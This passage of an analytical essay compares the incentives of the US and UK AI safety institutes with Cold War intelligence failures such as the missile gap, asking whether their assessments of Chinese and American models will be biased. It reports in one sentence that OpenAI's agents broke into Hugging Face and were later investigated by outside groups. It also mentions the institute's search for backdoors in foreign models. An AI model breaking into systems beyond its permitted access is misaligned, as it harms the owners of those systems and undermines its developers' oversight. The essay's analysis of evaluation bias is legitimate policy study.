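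| Secrecy | Increasingly | Less | Errors that last longer | Secret ratings that later match outside tests |
| Suppressed dissent | No formal channel, but no proven case | No known case | Too much certainty | Disagreements printed in the reports |

The institutes can run any model that its maker releases for download, so evidence is scarce in only part of their work. Cummings's worry about faked advances therefore applies mainly to unreleased models and military systems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that it is hard even to establish where the American and Chinese armed forces stand on AI, let alone compare them. Model tests can't provide that information. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month lead in models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting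 AI to military use. Officials are most likely to err when they treat a model's score as a measure of national power.

Scarce evidence can lead agencies to overestimate a threat or to underestimate it. In 1957 it allowed an inflated forecast of 500 missiles, and in 1990 it left most of Iraq's nuclear programme undetected.

Fear of blame for missing a threat pushes agencies to overstate threats. James Schlesinger, who later ran both the CIA and the Pentagon, thought a "Pearl Harbor complex" had driven the United States to build bombers and missiles to close imaginary gaps, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). An AI institute has less to fear from missing a threat than the CIA did. Neither institute can stop a release, so after a disaster the public might first blame the developer, or the officials who could have acted. CAISI also has more to fear from a false alarm,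 because an American company that loses sales will complain to the same administration that controls the institute's budget.

In the AI debate, it is easy to find sources who stand to gain from the threats they describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. It repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 1958 Convair, which made the Atlas missile, similarly warned that the CIA was missing Soviet tests.

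But the companies don't all want the same policy. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided. Each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. CAISI also doesn't have to rely on a company's description of a model the way analysts relied on Curveball. Developers' influence comes mainly from controlling access to unreleased models.

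CAISI has the problem of a dominant customer, since its staff now answer informally to the White House. But it isn't clear what the White House wants to hear, because some officials have boasted of America's lead in AI and others have warned that it is disappearing. The precedent therefore predicts findings that change with policy rather than steady exaggeration. UK AISI's published tests have many readers outside the British government, including companies and foreign governments, who would notice if its findings began to follow ministers' speeches.

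Secrecy is increasing in Washington. Leicht expects it to reinforce itself, because once the government classifies the reasons for its decisions about models, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make those decisions. During the missile gap, secrecy prolonged a false alarm because Eisenhower couldn't reveal the evidence from his spy planes. Secrecy about AI could just as easily keep a false reassurance from being corrected.

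But outside experts are much better placed than they were in 1960, when none of them had a satellite. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two private groups, METR and Redwood Research, evaluated what had gone wrong. Leicht hopes such groups will become better at testing than the NSA, which would make it harder to argue that only an intelligence agency has the necessary skill.

The evidence on dissent is the thinnest. Belfield and Ruhl write that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's objections to the missile estimates. That is true of the public debate, but the agencies did print the objections in the secret text of the estimates. No comparable objection from a CAISI tester has become public, which could mean that testers agree, settle their differences before publication, or keep quiet. A wave of resignations over a particular report would be a warning sign, but turnover alone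 would not, because testers can earn far more at AI companies.

### Foreign models and American ones

The older cases are a poor match for CAISI in one important respect, because CAISI also serves the American companies whose models it tests. The CIA had no duty to help the factories that made the Soviet weapons it assessed. Officials would also like to announce that America is ahead. These incentives should make CAISI too reassuring about American models and too alarming about foreign ones.

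The formula for false alarms shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would hurt the institute nine times as much as a false alarm about a Chinese one, which few people in Washington would complain about. It would then be in the institute's own interest to warn about a Chinese model once the chance of danger passed 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a false alarm about an American model hurt it three times as much as one about a Chinese model, the threshold for American models would be 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent. The institute would then warn about a Chinese model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, but not about an American model with the same chance. The numbers are invented, but the thresholds will differ whenever one kind of false alarm hurts the institute more than the other.

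Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) similarly argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race leads Americans to accept lower safety standards for their own military AI, which could leave those systems open to attack. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who during the arms race with the Soviet Union proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that engineers should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. If they set one before testing and applied it to every model, it would be much harder to judge American and Chinese models by different standards.

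So far the split is clearer in what CAISI looks for and publishes than in its measurements. It looks for backdoors only in adversaries' systems. Its known reports from the months after June 2026 covered Chinese models, though the one on GLM-5.2 was partly favourable.

The prediction is also less simple for capability than for safety, since someone in Washington could benefit from either a low or a high estimate of a Chinese model's abilities. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as able to match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. CAISI later likened it to older American models, perhaps because it wanted to show an American lead or because its tests were harder. If outside researchers repeatedly elicited much better performance from Chinese models than CAISI did, but no better performance from American ones, that would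 be good evidence of bias.

The split probably does not extend to the whole American government. Leicht points out that developers usually answer security questions with probabilities, saying for example that there will probably be few ways around a model's safeguards. Such answers do not satisfy intelligence officials, who may therefore demand more assurance about an American model than CAISI would. The Commerce Department issued the order against Fable 5, an American company's model and the target of the clearest overreaction of 2026, so an agency that promotes industry can also be too alarmed about an American product.

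UK AISI has less reason to favour American models over Chinese ones. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and the institute does not have to promote the companies it tests. But it relies on American developers for early access, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It also has a reason to find dangers, because its budget depends on public concern about AI. British analysts of the Soviet ICBM were in a similar position in 1960, and their estimates were closer to the truth than those of the Americans.

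Separate British tests are therefore a useful check on CAISI. The two institutes published separately on GLM-5.2, and on the British short tasks their estimates of its cyber lag agreed at about four months. This agreement is some evidence against a large American bias. The institutes gave up this check when they published jointly on Kimi K3.

### How far the inference reaches

Writers who argue from precedent tend to choose cases that went wrong. An article in War on the Rocks on a supposed gap in nuclear weapons cites the missile gap of 1960 and Team B's alarms in the 1970s as earlier false claims. These examples, like a list of famous surprise attacks, are not enough to work out how often such errors happen. Someone who dismissed reports of new Soviet missiles in 1966 as another missile gap would have missed a real build-up.

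The cases are also too few to show which conditions matter. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only about a dozen well-documented American, British and Israeli failures since 1941. Several of the conditions were present in both overestimates and underestimates. Secrecy surrounded both the missile gap and Pearl Harbor, and Israel had only one body assessing intelligence when it underestimated the danger in 1973. The six conditions are therefore better for predicting that an institute will make mistakes than for predicting which kind.

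CAISI is also much smaller than the Air Force or the CIA. Those two could argue about missiles for years because each had its own analysts and data, but CAISI is so small that a few departures or one instruction from the White House could change what it produces. However, CAISI doesn't buy weapons, so it has much less money at stake in an alarming answer than the Air Force did. Its estimates also pass through fewer hands, so there are fewer chances for someone to drop a caveat before publication.

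CAISI began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models little more than a year ago, and so far it has published too few to show whether its errors are consistently in one direction.
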